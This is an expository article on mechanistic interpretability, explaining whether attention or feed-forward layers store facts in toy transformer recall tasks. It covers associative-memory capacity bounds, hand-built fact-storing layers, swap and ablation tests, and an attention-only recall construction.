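# Whether attention or feed-forward layers store facts in toy transformer recall tasks

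## What does it mean to say that a fact is stored in attention or in a feed-forward layer?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A trained model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without consulting a reference work, so the connection between France and Paris must be somewhere in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this ability factual recall. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another. Feed-forward layers, also known as multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, transform the information at each position separately. In experiments on large pretrained models, researchers have mostly located facts in the feed-forward layers. In small models, either kind of layer can hold them. Small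 models are useful to study because researchers can write out the weights by hand and prove what they do.

A fact here is a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (France, capital, Paris). A query supplies the subject and the relation, and the model must return the answer. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) turned this into a synthetic task simple enough to prove theorems about, and most later work on toy models starts from their version.

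### The parts of a one-layer transformer

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the toy task every subject, relation and answer is a single token. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers.

In a standard transformer, each position carries a running sum called the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input ("reads" from it) and adds its result back ("writes" to it). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

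Attention comes first. An attention layer consists of $H$ heads that work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices of size $d_h \times d$, where $d_h$ is the head dimension: query, key, value and output. Consider the last position of the prompt, where the answer has to come out. The head multiplies the last token's vector by the query matrix and every token's vector by the key matrix. The inner product of the query with each key gives that token a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that sum to one. If "France" has a much higher score than the other tokens, almost all the weight falls on "France". The head then forms the weighted average of the token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and multiplies it by the two remaining matrices:

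$$\text{head output} = W_O^\top W_V \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t x_t$$

The query-key weights determine which tokens a head reads, and the value-output weights determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two operations are fully separable. The value-output matrix, $W_O^\top W_V$, is a linear map, and it is the part of attention that can hold facts. It may copy the vector for France to the last position, or it may turn that vector into a combination of answers about France. The layer's output is the sum of what its heads write.

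Next, the feed-forward layer takes a vector $x$ and computes $V^\top \sigma(Wx)$, where $W$ and $V$ are matrices of size $m \times d$, $m$ is the hidden width, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each of the $m$ intermediate values. The layer handles one position at a time, so at the last position it can use "France" from elsewhere in the prompt only if attention has already brought that information there.

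Finally, the model takes the inner product of the resulting vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. It returns the token with the largest inner product, a rule called argmax decoding.

In this scheme, attention has $4Hdd_h$ parameters and the feed-forward layer has $2md$. With the usual proportions, $Hd_h = d$ and $m = 4d$, the feed-forward layer has twice as many parameters as attention. For example, when $d = 64$, the feed-forward layer has 32,768 parameters and attention has 16,384.

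The model that Nichani and colleagues study departs from the standard design in one respect. It has a bypass around the feed-forward layer and none around attention. If $A(X)$ is the summed output of the heads for a prompt $X$, the model computes

$$F(X) = A(X) + V^\top \sigma\big(W A(X)\big)$$

Everything that reaches the output has therefore passed through the attention weights. This choice considerably affects what an experiment on such a model can show.

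### The synthetic recall task

The task begins with a dictionary of facts over $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, with exactly one answer for each pair, hence $SR$ facts in all. "A city in France" would not qualify as a query, since it has many answers. To build a prompt of $T$ tokens, one first picks a subject and a relation. They go into two different positions chosen at random among the first $T - 1$. Random noise tokens fill the other places, and an end token, the same in every prompt, takes the last. The correct continuation is the answer. With $T = 8$ and noise tokens n1, n2 and so on, a sample looks like this:

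> n7, France, n2, n9, capital, n4, n1, end → Paris

The order of "France" and "capital" doesn't matter in this task. A token has the same embedding in every position, so the model receives no information about order.

To solve this task, a model must pick the subject and the relation out of the noise and store the answer for every pair. Only attention can pick them out, because only attention moves information between positions. The answers could be stored in either attention or the feed-forward layer, and the dispute is about which.

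One assumption behind the results is that the answer sets of different relations do not overlap, so no token is both a capital and a president. Knowing the relation therefore narrows the answer to at most $D$ candidates, where $D$ is the largest number of distinct answers that any one relation has. A model that ignored the subject could still guess right about once in $D$ attempts if the answers are evenly spread. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its relations all draw on one shared pool of answers, which makes the task strictly harder because knowing the relation no longer rules out any answers.

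The embeddings are random and fixed. For their capacity theorems, Nichani and colleagues draw each one independently and uniformly from the sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Two such vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a typical inner product of size $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the vector for France resembles the vector for Paris no more than it resembles any other. Because the embeddings cannot change, they cannot learn facts, which must instead be stored in attention or the feed-forward layer. The justification for fixing them is that the whole of a large network shares the same embeddings, so they cannot be tailored to one recall mechanism inside it. This is a reasonable argument for a theorem about one component, but a weaker one for a claim about trained language models, which do learn their embeddings.

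A fact counts as recalled when the right answer scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary, by any margin. The theorems require this on every prompt, while the experiments count a set of facts as stored once accuracy reaches 99%. One experiment uses 32 subjects, 32 relations and $D = 8$, so 1,024 facts, with prompts of 32 tokens. The answers are assigned at random within each relation's set, so no pattern links one fact to the next and the network has to memorise them. Testing uses the same facts with fresh noise, so it measures recall rather than inference to new facts.

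| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $S$, $R$ | number of subjects, number of relations |
| $D$ | largest number of distinct answers for any one relation |
| $d$ | length of the embedding vectors |
| $H$, $d_h$ | number of attention heads, dimension of each head |
| $m$ | hidden width of the feed-forward layer |

### Three senses of "stored in"

Papers on this subject say that facts are "stored in" a component and mean at least three different things by it. The weakest claim is that some setting of the component's weights would hold the facts. This is the sense of a construction: a theorist writes the weights down and proves that they give the right answers. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, give the definition its exact form. Let $k_i$ be the input vector for query $i$, $v_j$ the vector for answer $j$, and $f(i)$ the correct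 answer to query $i$. A component $g$ stores the set of facts if, for every query $i$ and every wrong answer $j$,

$$\langle g(k_i), v_{f(i)} \rangle > \langle g(k_i), v_j \rangle$$

The definition of storing a fact must be relative to the embeddings. If we swapped the vectors for Paris and Tokyo, the same weights would store the claim that Tokyo is the capital of France.

A construction is a set of weights chosen by hand to store facts. It proves that storage is possible and gives a size that is sufficient. Nichani and colleagues supply one for attention alone, which shows that attention can hold facts, and one for attention with a feed-forward layer. But a construction doesn't show that training finds the same weights. Dugan and colleagues found that feed-forward layers trained by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error, needed about 20 times fewer parameters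 than their own hand-built layers to store the same facts, so the trained weights can hardly be a copy of the construction. Theorists sometimes start from a construction. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) assumes a feed-forward layer already built to hold the facts, so "the MLP stores the facts" is a premise there rather than a finding. The assumption makes the analysis tractable, and the paper then checks that pretrained layers behave similarly on its task.

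Ablation supports a claim about a particular trained model. The experimenter deletes a component, or replaces its output with something uninformative, and measures how much recall drops. A large drop shows that the model depends on the component, but not that the component stored the facts. Setting the attention output to zero in the formula for $F(X)$ above leaves $V^\top \sigma(0)$, which is the same vector for every prompt. Recall then collapses even if the feed-forward layer stores every fact, because that layer no longer receives the subject and relation. Deleting the feed-forward layer is more informative because the attention output still gets through, but a drop there is also ambiguous. The layer may have stored the answers, or it may only have selected one from several that the incoming vector already contained.

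A small drop in recall after a component is removed doesn't show that the component lacks the fact. Another component may hold the same fact, and in deep networks later layers may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of ablations during factual recall, found that when one attention layer was removed, another increased its effect to compensate. The paper raises the question of which layer should then be called responsible. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across many later layers in several models, though it was imperfect and noisy. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), ablation can both understate a component's importance and misattribute what it did. Part of the problem is that a deletion gives a single data point, which can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that always responds in proportion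 to changes in its input. Compensation by later layers is less of a problem in one-layer models, where only the feed-forward layer comes after attention and nothing comes after the feed-forward layer, but a small drop can still mislead if both store the fact.

The swap test is stricter. It replaces a component with one that holds different facts and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If the answers change to match the new facts, the facts were stored in the component. Dugan and colleagues devised a test of this kind because a transformer with a fact-storing feed-forward layer might not use that layer and might instead store the facts in its attention weights. They built a feed-forward layer that held a set of facts, froze it inside a one-layer transformer, and trained the rest of the network to answer queries in which a single key token stood among junk tokens. They then replaced the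 layer with one that held a different set of facts. Without further training, the model answered queries about the new facts with over 99% accuracy.

This is strong evidence about where those models stored facts, but much weaker evidence about where facts are stored when training is unconstrained. To reach that figure, the experimenters shared the embeddings between the transformer and the inserted layer, removed the bypasses, froze a normalisation step, and fixed attention's value and output matrices to the identity. The last change meant that attention could only copy what it read, so it could not store facts in the value-output matrix, its natural place for them.

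A failed swap is also hard to interpret, because the facts may have been elsewhere or the new component may have been trained on inputs encoded differently. Two feed-forward layers trained with different random embeddings would not be interchangeable even if both stored every fact. The same caution applies to value-output matrices, which have to match the query-key weights that determine which tokens each head attends to. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) adapts swapping to pretrained models by moving finetuned weights from one model into another, component by component.

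### The same answers from different weights

Each of these tests examines the model's internals, because a list of prompts and answers cannot show where the facts are stored. Models with different weights can give the same answers, and some of these differences don't affect where the facts are. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The rotation may change every weight, but each component still performs the same function.

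Other differences change where the facts are stored. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, once with trainable embeddings and once with embeddings frozen at random values. With $d = 512$, both versions reached perfect accuracy on all 65,536 pairs. In the frozen version, the facts had to be in the attention and feed-forward weights. In the trainable version, a linear map could read the answers off the subject embeddings. In another swap test, they kept the trained feed-forward layer but substituted subject embeddings computed to encode new facts, and the model gave many of the new answers without retraining.

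Changing the architecture can also change where an association is stored. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) trained one- and two-layer transformers to copy a token from earlier in the prompt while a common noise token competed with it. Models with feed-forward layers stored the association with the noise token in those layers and used attention for the copying. In models without feed-forward layers, the value matrix of attention handled both, in separate subspaces. Removing a layer before training therefore shows what the remaining parts can learn to do, while removing it afterwards shows what the trained model relies on.

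A toy transformer can answer all $SR$ queries correctly with many different settings of its weights. Some settings store the facts in the value-output matrices, some in the feed-forward layer, and some split them between the two. The precise question is which of these solutions training selects, and how we could tell. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether probing a larger model can show if a specific fact is stored in the value-output matrices or the feed-forward layer.

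Errors may reveal differences between models that correct answers don't. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained models too small to hold all the facts, and compared the versions with learned and frozen embeddings at the same accuracy, about 57%. With learned embeddings, 84% of the errors were answers for the right subject but the wrong relation, compared with 39% with frozen embeddings.

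## How many facts can a single weight matrix or feed-forward layer hold?

Whether training puts facts into value-output matrices or into a feed-forward layer depends partly on how many facts each can hold. To measure this capacity, theorists study each component outside the transformer, giving it input vectors directly. Suppose there are $N$ inputs with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_N$, $M$ possible outputs with vectors $u_1, \dots, u_M$, and a function $f$ that assigns each input its correct output. In the recall task, an input would represent a subject-relation pair, so $N$ would equal $SR$. Argmax decoding turns the component's output for $e_x$ into an answer. The embeddings are again random unit vectors, except in the small example below.

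### Outer products and cross-talk

A single matrix can store a pair as an outer product. The matrix $u e^\top$ sends the input $e$ to $u$, and it sends any input perpendicular to $e$ to zero. To store $N$ pairs, one adds up their outer products:

$$W = \sum_{x=1}^{N} u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

This design is a linear associative memory, and it goes back to neural-network research of the early 1970s. All the pairs share the same $d^2$ numbers, so they interfere with one another. For input $x$, the score of output $y$ is

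$$u_y^\top W e_x = \langle u_y, u_{f(x)} \rangle + \sum_{z \neq x} \langle u_y, u_{f(z)} \rangle \langle e_z, e_x \rangle$$

The first term is the signal. It comes from the stored pair that matches the query, and it equals 1 for the right answer. The sum is the cross-talk, which is what every other stored pair adds to the score.

Take three unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to one another, and use them both as inputs and as outputs, with input 1 paired with output 1 and so on. Any two different vectors in the set have inner product $-1/2$. For input 1, the stored pairs contribute to the three scores as follows:

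| Output | From pair 1 | From pair 2 | From pair 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

The correct output scores 2.25 higher than each of the others, and by symmetry the same holds for the other two inputs. It also holds for all six one-to-one assignments of outputs to inputs, because the scores depend only on the inner products. A 2 by 2 matrix can therefore store three pairs, even though a plane has at most two mutually perpendicular directions.

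In this arrangement the cross-talk happens to help, adding 0.5 to the correct output's score, but less regular arrangements can fail. In *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023) draw an example with three input-output pairs in the plane. When the first input is given, cross-talk makes the second output score higher than the correct one.

### Why a matrix can store about $d^2$ pairs

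Perpendicular embeddings would remove cross-talk altogether, but only $d$ perpendicular vectors fit in $d$ dimensions. The memory would then use $d^2$ numbers to store $d$ pairs, and Nichani and colleagues note that $d$ is the most pairs such embeddings allow. Random vectors are only nearly perpendicular, so they cause some cross-talk, but far more of them can fit.

By a rough estimate, the capacity is about $d^2$ facts. Each cross-talk term multiplies two inner products of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its size is about $1/d$. The terms have random signs, so $N$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$, which stays below the signal of 1 as long as $N$ is smaller than $d^2$.

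Theorem 1 of Nichani and colleagues makes the estimate precise. If $f$ is one-to-one and $d^2$ exceeds $N$ by a factor polynomial in $\log N$, then with high probability the outer-product matrix gives the right answer for every input. The proof uses the decoding margin, which is the right answer's score minus that of a given competitor. Over the random choice of embeddings, the margin has a mean of exactly 1 and a variance of about $2/d + 2N/d^2$. The logarithms appear because all $N(M-1)$ margins must be positive at once, and the more margins there are, the lower the smallest one is likely to be.

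This capacity depends on counting recall as correct whenever the right output ranks first, even if the vector that comes out of the matrix is a poor copy of $u_{f(x)}$. If the outputs had to be exact, a linear map could send at most $d$ independent inputs to outputs of our choosing. Hopfield networks, an associative memory from the 1980s, have to reproduce the stored pattern itself, and Nichani and colleagues attribute their improvement from $d$ to $d^2$ over those networks to this difference.

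The theorem also covers matrices of limited rank, which matters for attention because a head's value-output matrix has rank at most $d_h$. A matrix of rank $m$ can store about $md$ pairs, again up to logarithmic factors. One step of gradient descent from zero, on a loss that rewards the inner product between the matrix's output and the right answer, produces the outer-product sum.

### The exact limit for one matrix

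Other matrices can store more pairs than the outer-product sum. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that for embeddings with independent Gaussian entries, as $d$ grows, some matrix recalls all $N$ one-to-one pairs if $N \log N$ is below $d^2/2$, and no matrix does if it is above. (Logarithms are natural unless marked otherwise.) Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, independently reached the same constant through a simplified problem in which each input has its own set of competing outputs. They put the limit for the outer-product sum at $N \log N = d^2/8$. For $d = 1{,}000$, these formulas give about 46,500 pairs for the best matrix and 13,200 for the outer-product sum, compared with 1,000 for perpendicular embeddings. Convergence is slow, so the formulas are only approximate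 at finite $d$, and the matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues trained stored somewhat more than the formula for the best matrix predicts.

The factor of four arises because the right scores vary more in the outer-product memory than in the optimal matrix. If the scores are rescaled so that those of wrong answers have variance 1, the highest of $N$ wrong scores is about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$, and the right score has to exceed this threshold. In the outer-product memory, the right scores also have variance 1, so the lowest of the $N$ right scores is about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ below their average. The average must therefore be twice the threshold. Since that average is proportional to $d/\sqrt{N}$, doubling it means storing a quarter as many facts. In the optimal matrix, the right scores barely vary. Giorlandino and colleagues found that they cluster just above the threshold, while the wrong scores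 keep the bell-shaped distribution they would have by chance.

Giorlandino and colleagues also computed the limit for low-rank matrices. $N \log N$ can reach $0.46\,d^2$ at rank $d/2$ and $0.31\,d^2$ at rank $d/4$. At rank $d/4$, the two factors contain half as many numbers as the full matrix but hold more than 60% as many facts. They proved that matrices of these ranks can reach these values. The proof that higher values are impossible covers only the simplified problem so far.

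Whether the logarithm appears in these formulas depends on what counts as recall. Barnfield and colleagues showed that if $N$ grows in proportion to $d^2$, without the logarithm, no matrix can put every right answer first. A matrix can still rank the right answers near the top, which would be enough if a later step chose from a short list.

### What happens when many inputs share an answer

Theorem 1 assumes that every input has its own output, but real facts often share one. Dozens of countries, for example, have "Africa" as their continent. Suppose $C$ inputs have the same output $y$, and we query some other input $x$. Each of the $C$ stored pairs contributes $\langle u_y, u_y \rangle \langle e_z, e_x \rangle = \langle e_z, e_x \rangle$ to the score of $y$, where $z$ is the stored input. The output factor is now 1, whereas it is small when the outputs differ. The contributions therefore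 add up to about $\sqrt{C/d}$ instead of $\sqrt{C}/d$, so a popular answer can cause errors once $C$ approaches $d$. Cabannes and colleagues proved a version of this: if the memory stores all pairs with equal weight and one output has at least $3(d+1)$ inputs, the expected error rate is at least 1 in 20.

Choosing a better matrix does not remove the problem. With only two possible outputs, the answer depends on the sign of $(u_1 - u_2)^\top W e_x$, which is the inner product of $e_x$ with a single vector of $d$ numbers. The rest of the matrix has no effect. Such a classifier can store a number of arbitrary labels proportional to $d$. In general, with $M$ possible outputs, at most $Md$ numbers in the matrix affect the answers, so most of its parameters go unused when $M$ is small.

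In the extreme case where all three vectors in the plane have output 1, the outer-product sum is $u_1(e_1 + e_2 + e_3)^\top$, which is zero because the vectors sum to zero. No other 2 by 2 matrix could store these pairs either. Output 1 would have to score higher than output 2 for each input, but by linearity the three score differences sum to zero.

Cabannes and colleagues studied which pairs a memory should keep when it can't hold them all. They considered inputs whose frequencies follow a power law, with the $x$-th most common input appearing in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. The best policy in their analysis is to store roughly the $d$ most common inputs with equal weight and leave out the rest, which gives an error of order $d^{-(\alpha-1)}$. If the memory instead stores every pair in proportion to its frequency, the error falls only as $d^{-(\alpha-1)/2\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, doubling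 $d$ halves the error under the first policy and reduces it by about 16% under the second.

### How a feed-forward layer reduces cross-talk

The capacity of a feed-forward layer $V^\top \sigma(W e_x)$ can keep growing with its width $m$ because the function $\sigma$ is nonlinear. Without $\sigma$, the layer would reduce to the single $d \times d$ matrix $V^\top W$, and making it wider than $d$ would not increase its capacity. Nichani and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that a suitable layer stores $N$ pairs whenever $md$ exceeds $N$ by logarithmic factors, so capacity is again nearly proportional to the layer's parameter count, $2md$.

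The construction starts with random features. Each hidden unit $i$ has a random vector $w_i$ of input weights, so its activation is $\sigma(\langle w_i, e_x \rangle)$. Its output weights are a sum over all the stored pairs,

$$v_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{z=1}^{N} u_{f(z)}\, h_k(\langle w_i, e_z \rangle)$$

where $h_k$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $k$. These polynomials have a useful property: if we average $h_k(\langle w, e_z \rangle)\,\sigma(\langle w, e_x \rangle)$ over random Gaussian vectors $w$, the result is proportional to $\langle e_x, e_z \rangle^k$. With enough hidden units, the layer's output is therefore close to

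$$\sum_{z=1}^{N} u_{f(z)} \langle e_x, e_z \rangle^k$$

up to a constant factor. For $k = 1$ this is the linear memory. Raising $k$ leaves the signal alone, since $\langle e_x, e_x \rangle^k = 1$, and shrinks everything else. In 64 dimensions a typical inner product between two random vectors is $1/8$, and its cube is $1/512$.

If the layer could compute these powers exactly, the variance of its cross-talk would be about $N/d^{k+1}$, which is negligible for moderate $k$. But a finite number of hidden units only approximates the average, and the approximation error adds a variance of order $N/(md)$, which sets the capacity. The higher powers also solve the problem of answers shared by many inputs, because each of the $C$ inputs that share an answer contributes only a tiny $k$-th power, so Theorem 2 does not need $f$ to be one-to-one.

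Unlike the short statement, the formal version of the theorem requires the activation $\sigma$ to be a polynomial of high enough degree and $d$ to be at least $N^\epsilon$ for some fixed $\epsilon$. The smaller $\epsilon$ is, the higher the powers of $\log N$ in the extra size the layer needs. The full proof also uses a linear approximation of the layer around its random starting weights, known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and later papers call the design the NTK construction.

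Trained components behave much as the theorems predict. Nichani and colleagues trained single matrices and ReLU feed-forward layers to store $f(x) = x$. Storing this function is no easier than storing any other one-to-one assignment, because the input and output vectors are independent and each pair has to be learned separately. For each size, they searched for the largest $N$ that reached 99% accuracy. $N \log N$ grew in proportion to $d^2$ in the single matrices and to $md$ in the feed-forward layers. When they limited the feed-forward layers to 32 possible outputs, $N$ itself grew in proportion to $md$, with no logarithm. These results support the predicted scaling, but they don't measure where perfect recall fails, because a 99% criterion tolerates a few errors. Since the layers used ReLU, the results also suggest that the proof assumes a polynomial activation only for convenience.

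### Counting bits

No storage scheme can do much better, because the weights have to contain the information in the facts. If $f$ is random, there are $M^N$ equally likely assignments, and a memory of $B$ bits can distinguish at most $2^B$ of them, so perfect recall needs at least $N \log_2 M$ bits. For 1,000 inputs and 1,024 outputs, that is 10,000 bits. Theorem 7 of Nichani and colleagues extends this to imperfect memories, showing that the expected loss is at least $\log M$ times the total frequency of the inputs that don't fit, even if the memory keeps the most frequent ones.

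The bound includes only the component's weights. It leaves out the embeddings because they are fixed before anyone chooses the facts. If training could adjust the embeddings, the bound would have to include them too.

Counting bits rather than parameters also accounts for how precise each parameter must be. Earlier theoretical work showed that networks can memorise $N$ labels with only about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, but each parameter then needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits. Nichani and colleagues argue that training at realistic precision could not learn such weights, which store the data in distant decimal places. Their own matrix does not need such precision. With high probability, the correct answer's score leads by at least $1/2$, and rounding every entry to a grid finer than $1/(8d)$ changes any score by less than $1/8$, so each entry takes a number of bits proportional to $\log d$.

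At the exact limit for one matrix, $N \log N = d^2/2$, the best matrix holds about 0.72 bits of factual information per parameter, and the outer-product sum holds 0.18.

### Smaller feed-forward layers built by hand

The NTK construction is nearly optimal only if logarithmic factors are ignored. By Dugan and colleagues' count, the proof requires about $N \log^{12} M$ parameters, while the information bound is $N \log M$ if each parameter has a fixed number of bits. The extra factor of $\log^{11} M$ exceeds $10^{11}$ when $M = 100{,}000$. In experiments, the construction needs far fewer parameters than the proof requires, but its parameter count still grows faster than that of trained layers as more facts are stored in a fixed embedding dimension.

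Dugan and colleagues proposed a layer made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps each input to a short code for its answer, and the decoder, a random matrix, expands the code into a vector of length $d$. An encoder that produced the full output vector exactly would need about $Nd$ parameters. But the right answer only has to rank first, and the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a classical result on random projections, implies that a code of length proportional to $\log M$ preserves the ranking.

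The encoder is a gated layer, a type common in current language models. It computes $\sigma(Gx) \odot (Ax)$, where $\odot$ multiplies two projections of the input entry by entry. With $G$ fixed at random values, the output is linear in $A$, so requiring one coordinate of the code to be right for all $N$ inputs gives $N$ linear equations. For almost any set of input vectors, these equations have a solution once $A$ contains at least $N$ numbers. Each coordinate therefore takes about $2N$ parameters, and the whole layer needs on the order of $N \log M$, which matches the information bound.

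That figure holds when the output vectors are well separated. For the general case Dugan and colleagues define the decodability of a set of outputs,

$$\rho = \min_i \; \max_{\|t\| = 1} \; \min_{j \neq i} \; \frac{\langle u_i - u_j,\, t \rangle}{\|u_i - u_j\|}$$

For each output $i$, $\rho$ considers the direction $t$ that most clearly separates it from its closest competitor, and takes the smallest such separation across all outputs. The three vectors at 120 degrees have $\rho \approx 0.87$. The best direction is not always the output's own vector. If $u_2 = 2u_1$, a layer that produces $u_1$ gives output 2 the higher score, so it has to produce $-u_1$ to select output 1. The number of parameters in the construction is proportional to $N \log M / \rho^2$.

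Dugan and colleagues found that decodability, $\rho$, accounted for more than 97% of the variation in the layer size needed to store a given number of facts, both in layers they constructed by hand and in layers trained by gradient descent. A more familiar measure, the largest inner product between any two normalised outputs, accounted for 44% and 10%, respectively. When the output vectors were badly stretched in some directions, a linear transformation that evened them out reduced the size of the constructed layers by a factor of up to 32.

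Their construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the NTK construction. Its encoder and decoder both contribute to the twentyfold gap that remains between it and trained layers. Training the encoder instead of constructing it raised capacity about threefold, training the decoder about fourfold, and training both about eightfold.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, went back to the outer-product memory, also known as a Hebbian memory after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Write a feed-forward layer as $B\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of hidden activations. Take $N$ examples $x_i$, let $y_i = B\phi(x_i)$ be the layer's own outputs on them, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, then for every input $z$

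$$B\phi(z) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, K(x_i, z), \qquad K(x, z) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi(z)$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar the layer's representations of two inputs are. The identity follows because the average of $y_i \phi(x_i)^\top$ is $B\Sigma$ and the $\Sigma$ cancels. It holds for any layer, even one with random weights, so it is not evidence that trained layers store facts. It is useful for design because it reduces building a good memory to choosing a kernel that is large when the two inputs are the same and small otherwise.

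The kernel that Garcia and colleagues chose is the squared inner product. Their layer applies two random projections to the input and multiplies the results entry by entry, which approximates $\langle x, z \rangle^2$, and its output matrix is a plain sum of outer products between answers and hidden activations. For random embeddings they proved that every margin is at least

$$1 - c\sqrt{\frac{N \log N}{md}}$$

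for some constant $c$. The 1 is the signal and the rest is cross-talk. All facts are safe once $md$ is a large enough multiple of $N \log N$, so a layer with $P$ parameters holds on the order of $P / \log P$ facts. This removes the eleven surplus logarithms with a much simpler layer than the encoder-decoder. The match with the information bound is in parameters, and the construction still needs an extra logarithmic factor in total bits if precision is limited.

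A layer needs more parameters when its embeddings are clustered. The general version of the bound multiplies the cross-talk by three factors that grow with crowding among the inputs, crowding among the outputs, and overlap between the two resulting kinds of confusion. The parameter count grows with the square of the product of these factors, so doubling any one of them makes the layer four times as large.

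Garcia and colleagues reduced the parameter count most with a variant that fits each weight matrix to the data by least squares instead of drawing the projections at random. For the same number of facts, the NTK construction needed 10 to 104 times more parameters than this variant. The variant in turn needed about 6 to 10 times more parameters than layers trained by gradient descent.

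## How can attention recall facts without any feed-forward layer?

A value-output matrix can store nearly as many input-output pairs as it has parameters. But the matrix is linear, so a head that attends to both "France" and "capital" outputs a weighted sum of what it would output for each token alone. No part of the matrix corresponds to the pair (France, capital). Even so, Nichani and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that attention can answer every query in the recall task without a feed-forward layer, provided that no two relations share an answer.

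### Two lists with one answer in common

The construction stores lists of answers, one for each subject and one for each relation. The list for "France" holds every answer about France, and the list for "capital" holds every capital. One head reads the subject and another reads the relation. Each head outputs the sum of the embeddings of the answers on its token's list, and the attention layer adds the two outputs.

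Suppose the facts cover the capitals and currencies of France and Japan. If the embeddings were exactly perpendicular, the query (France, capital) would produce these scores:

| Answer | Vote from "France" | Vote from "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| euro | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| yen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In additive recall, the subject and the relation each raise the scores of possible answers, and the model adds these contributions together. Paris ranks first here because both raise its score.

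No other answer can receive both votes. Anything on the list for France is the answer for France under some relation. If it is also a capital, that relation must be "capital", because no other relation has capitals as answers. Subjects can still share an answer within one relation. If we add Germany, the euro is on the lists for France, Germany and "currency", and it still wins the query (Germany, currency) by two votes to one.

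The subjects' lists hold most of the stored information. Each subject has $R$ different answers, so these lists have $SR$ entries in total, one for each fact. The relations' lists add at most $RD$ entries. With 32 subjects, 32 relations and $D = 8$, the subjects' lists have 1,024 entries and the relations' lists have at most 256. The list for France does not record which entry is the capital, so the model also needs the list for "capital".

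### How the heads find the subject and the relation

The construction divides the subjects into groups, does the same with the relations, and assigns one head to each group. Let $G$ be the group of a particular head, and let $\varphi(z)$ be the embedding of token $z$. The query always comes from the end token. The head's query-key weights are

$$W_K^\top W_Q = \beta \Big( \sum_{z \in G} \varphi(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \varphi(\text{end}) \Big)\, \varphi(\text{end})^\top$$

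where $\beta$ is a large number. A token in $G$ then scores about $\beta$, the end token about $\beta/2$, and every other token about 0. With $\beta$ large enough, the softmax puts almost all the weight on the token with the highest score. If the prompt contains a member of $G$, the head reads it. Otherwise the head reads the end token, and its value-output matrix sends that token to zero, so the head writes nothing. Each prompt contains one subject and one relation, which means that exactly two heads contribute to the output.

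These query-key weights are a small associative memory, because they hold the whole group in superposition. A noise token's score is a sum of $|G|$ small inner products, with typical size $\beta\sqrt{|G|/d}$. The group must therefore be smaller than $d$ by a logarithmic factor, or the head would sometimes attend to noise tokens. The query-key matrix is a single outer product, however, so it has rank one and would fit in a head with query-key dimension 1.

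The value-output matrix needs more room. It is the outer-product memory again, now with several answers for each input:

$$W_O^\top W_V = \Big( \sum_{z \in G} \sum_{a \in A_z} \varphi(a)\, \varphi(z)^\top \Big) P$$

Here $A_z$ is the list of answers for token $z$. The random matrix $P$ limits the rank to $d_h$, maps the end token to zero, and roughly preserves the other inner products.

Nichani and colleagues prove that with random embeddings, every vote is, with high probability, within $1/5$ of its ideal value of 1 or 0. The right answer then scores at least $4/5 + 4/5 = 8/5$. A wrong answer has at most one vote with ideal value 1, so it scores at most $6/5 + 1/5 = 7/5$.

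### How large the attention layer must be

Up to logarithmic factors, the theorem asks for two things:

$$d \gtrsim \max(R, D), \qquad H d_h \gtrsim S + R$$

The condition on $d$ comes from the length of the lists. A head that attends to a subject writes $R$ answers into one vector, and a head that attends to a relation writes up to $D$. The inner product between an unrelated token and a sum of $R$ random unit vectors is typically about $\sqrt{R/d}$, so $d$ must exceed $25R$ to keep even this typical value below $1/5$.

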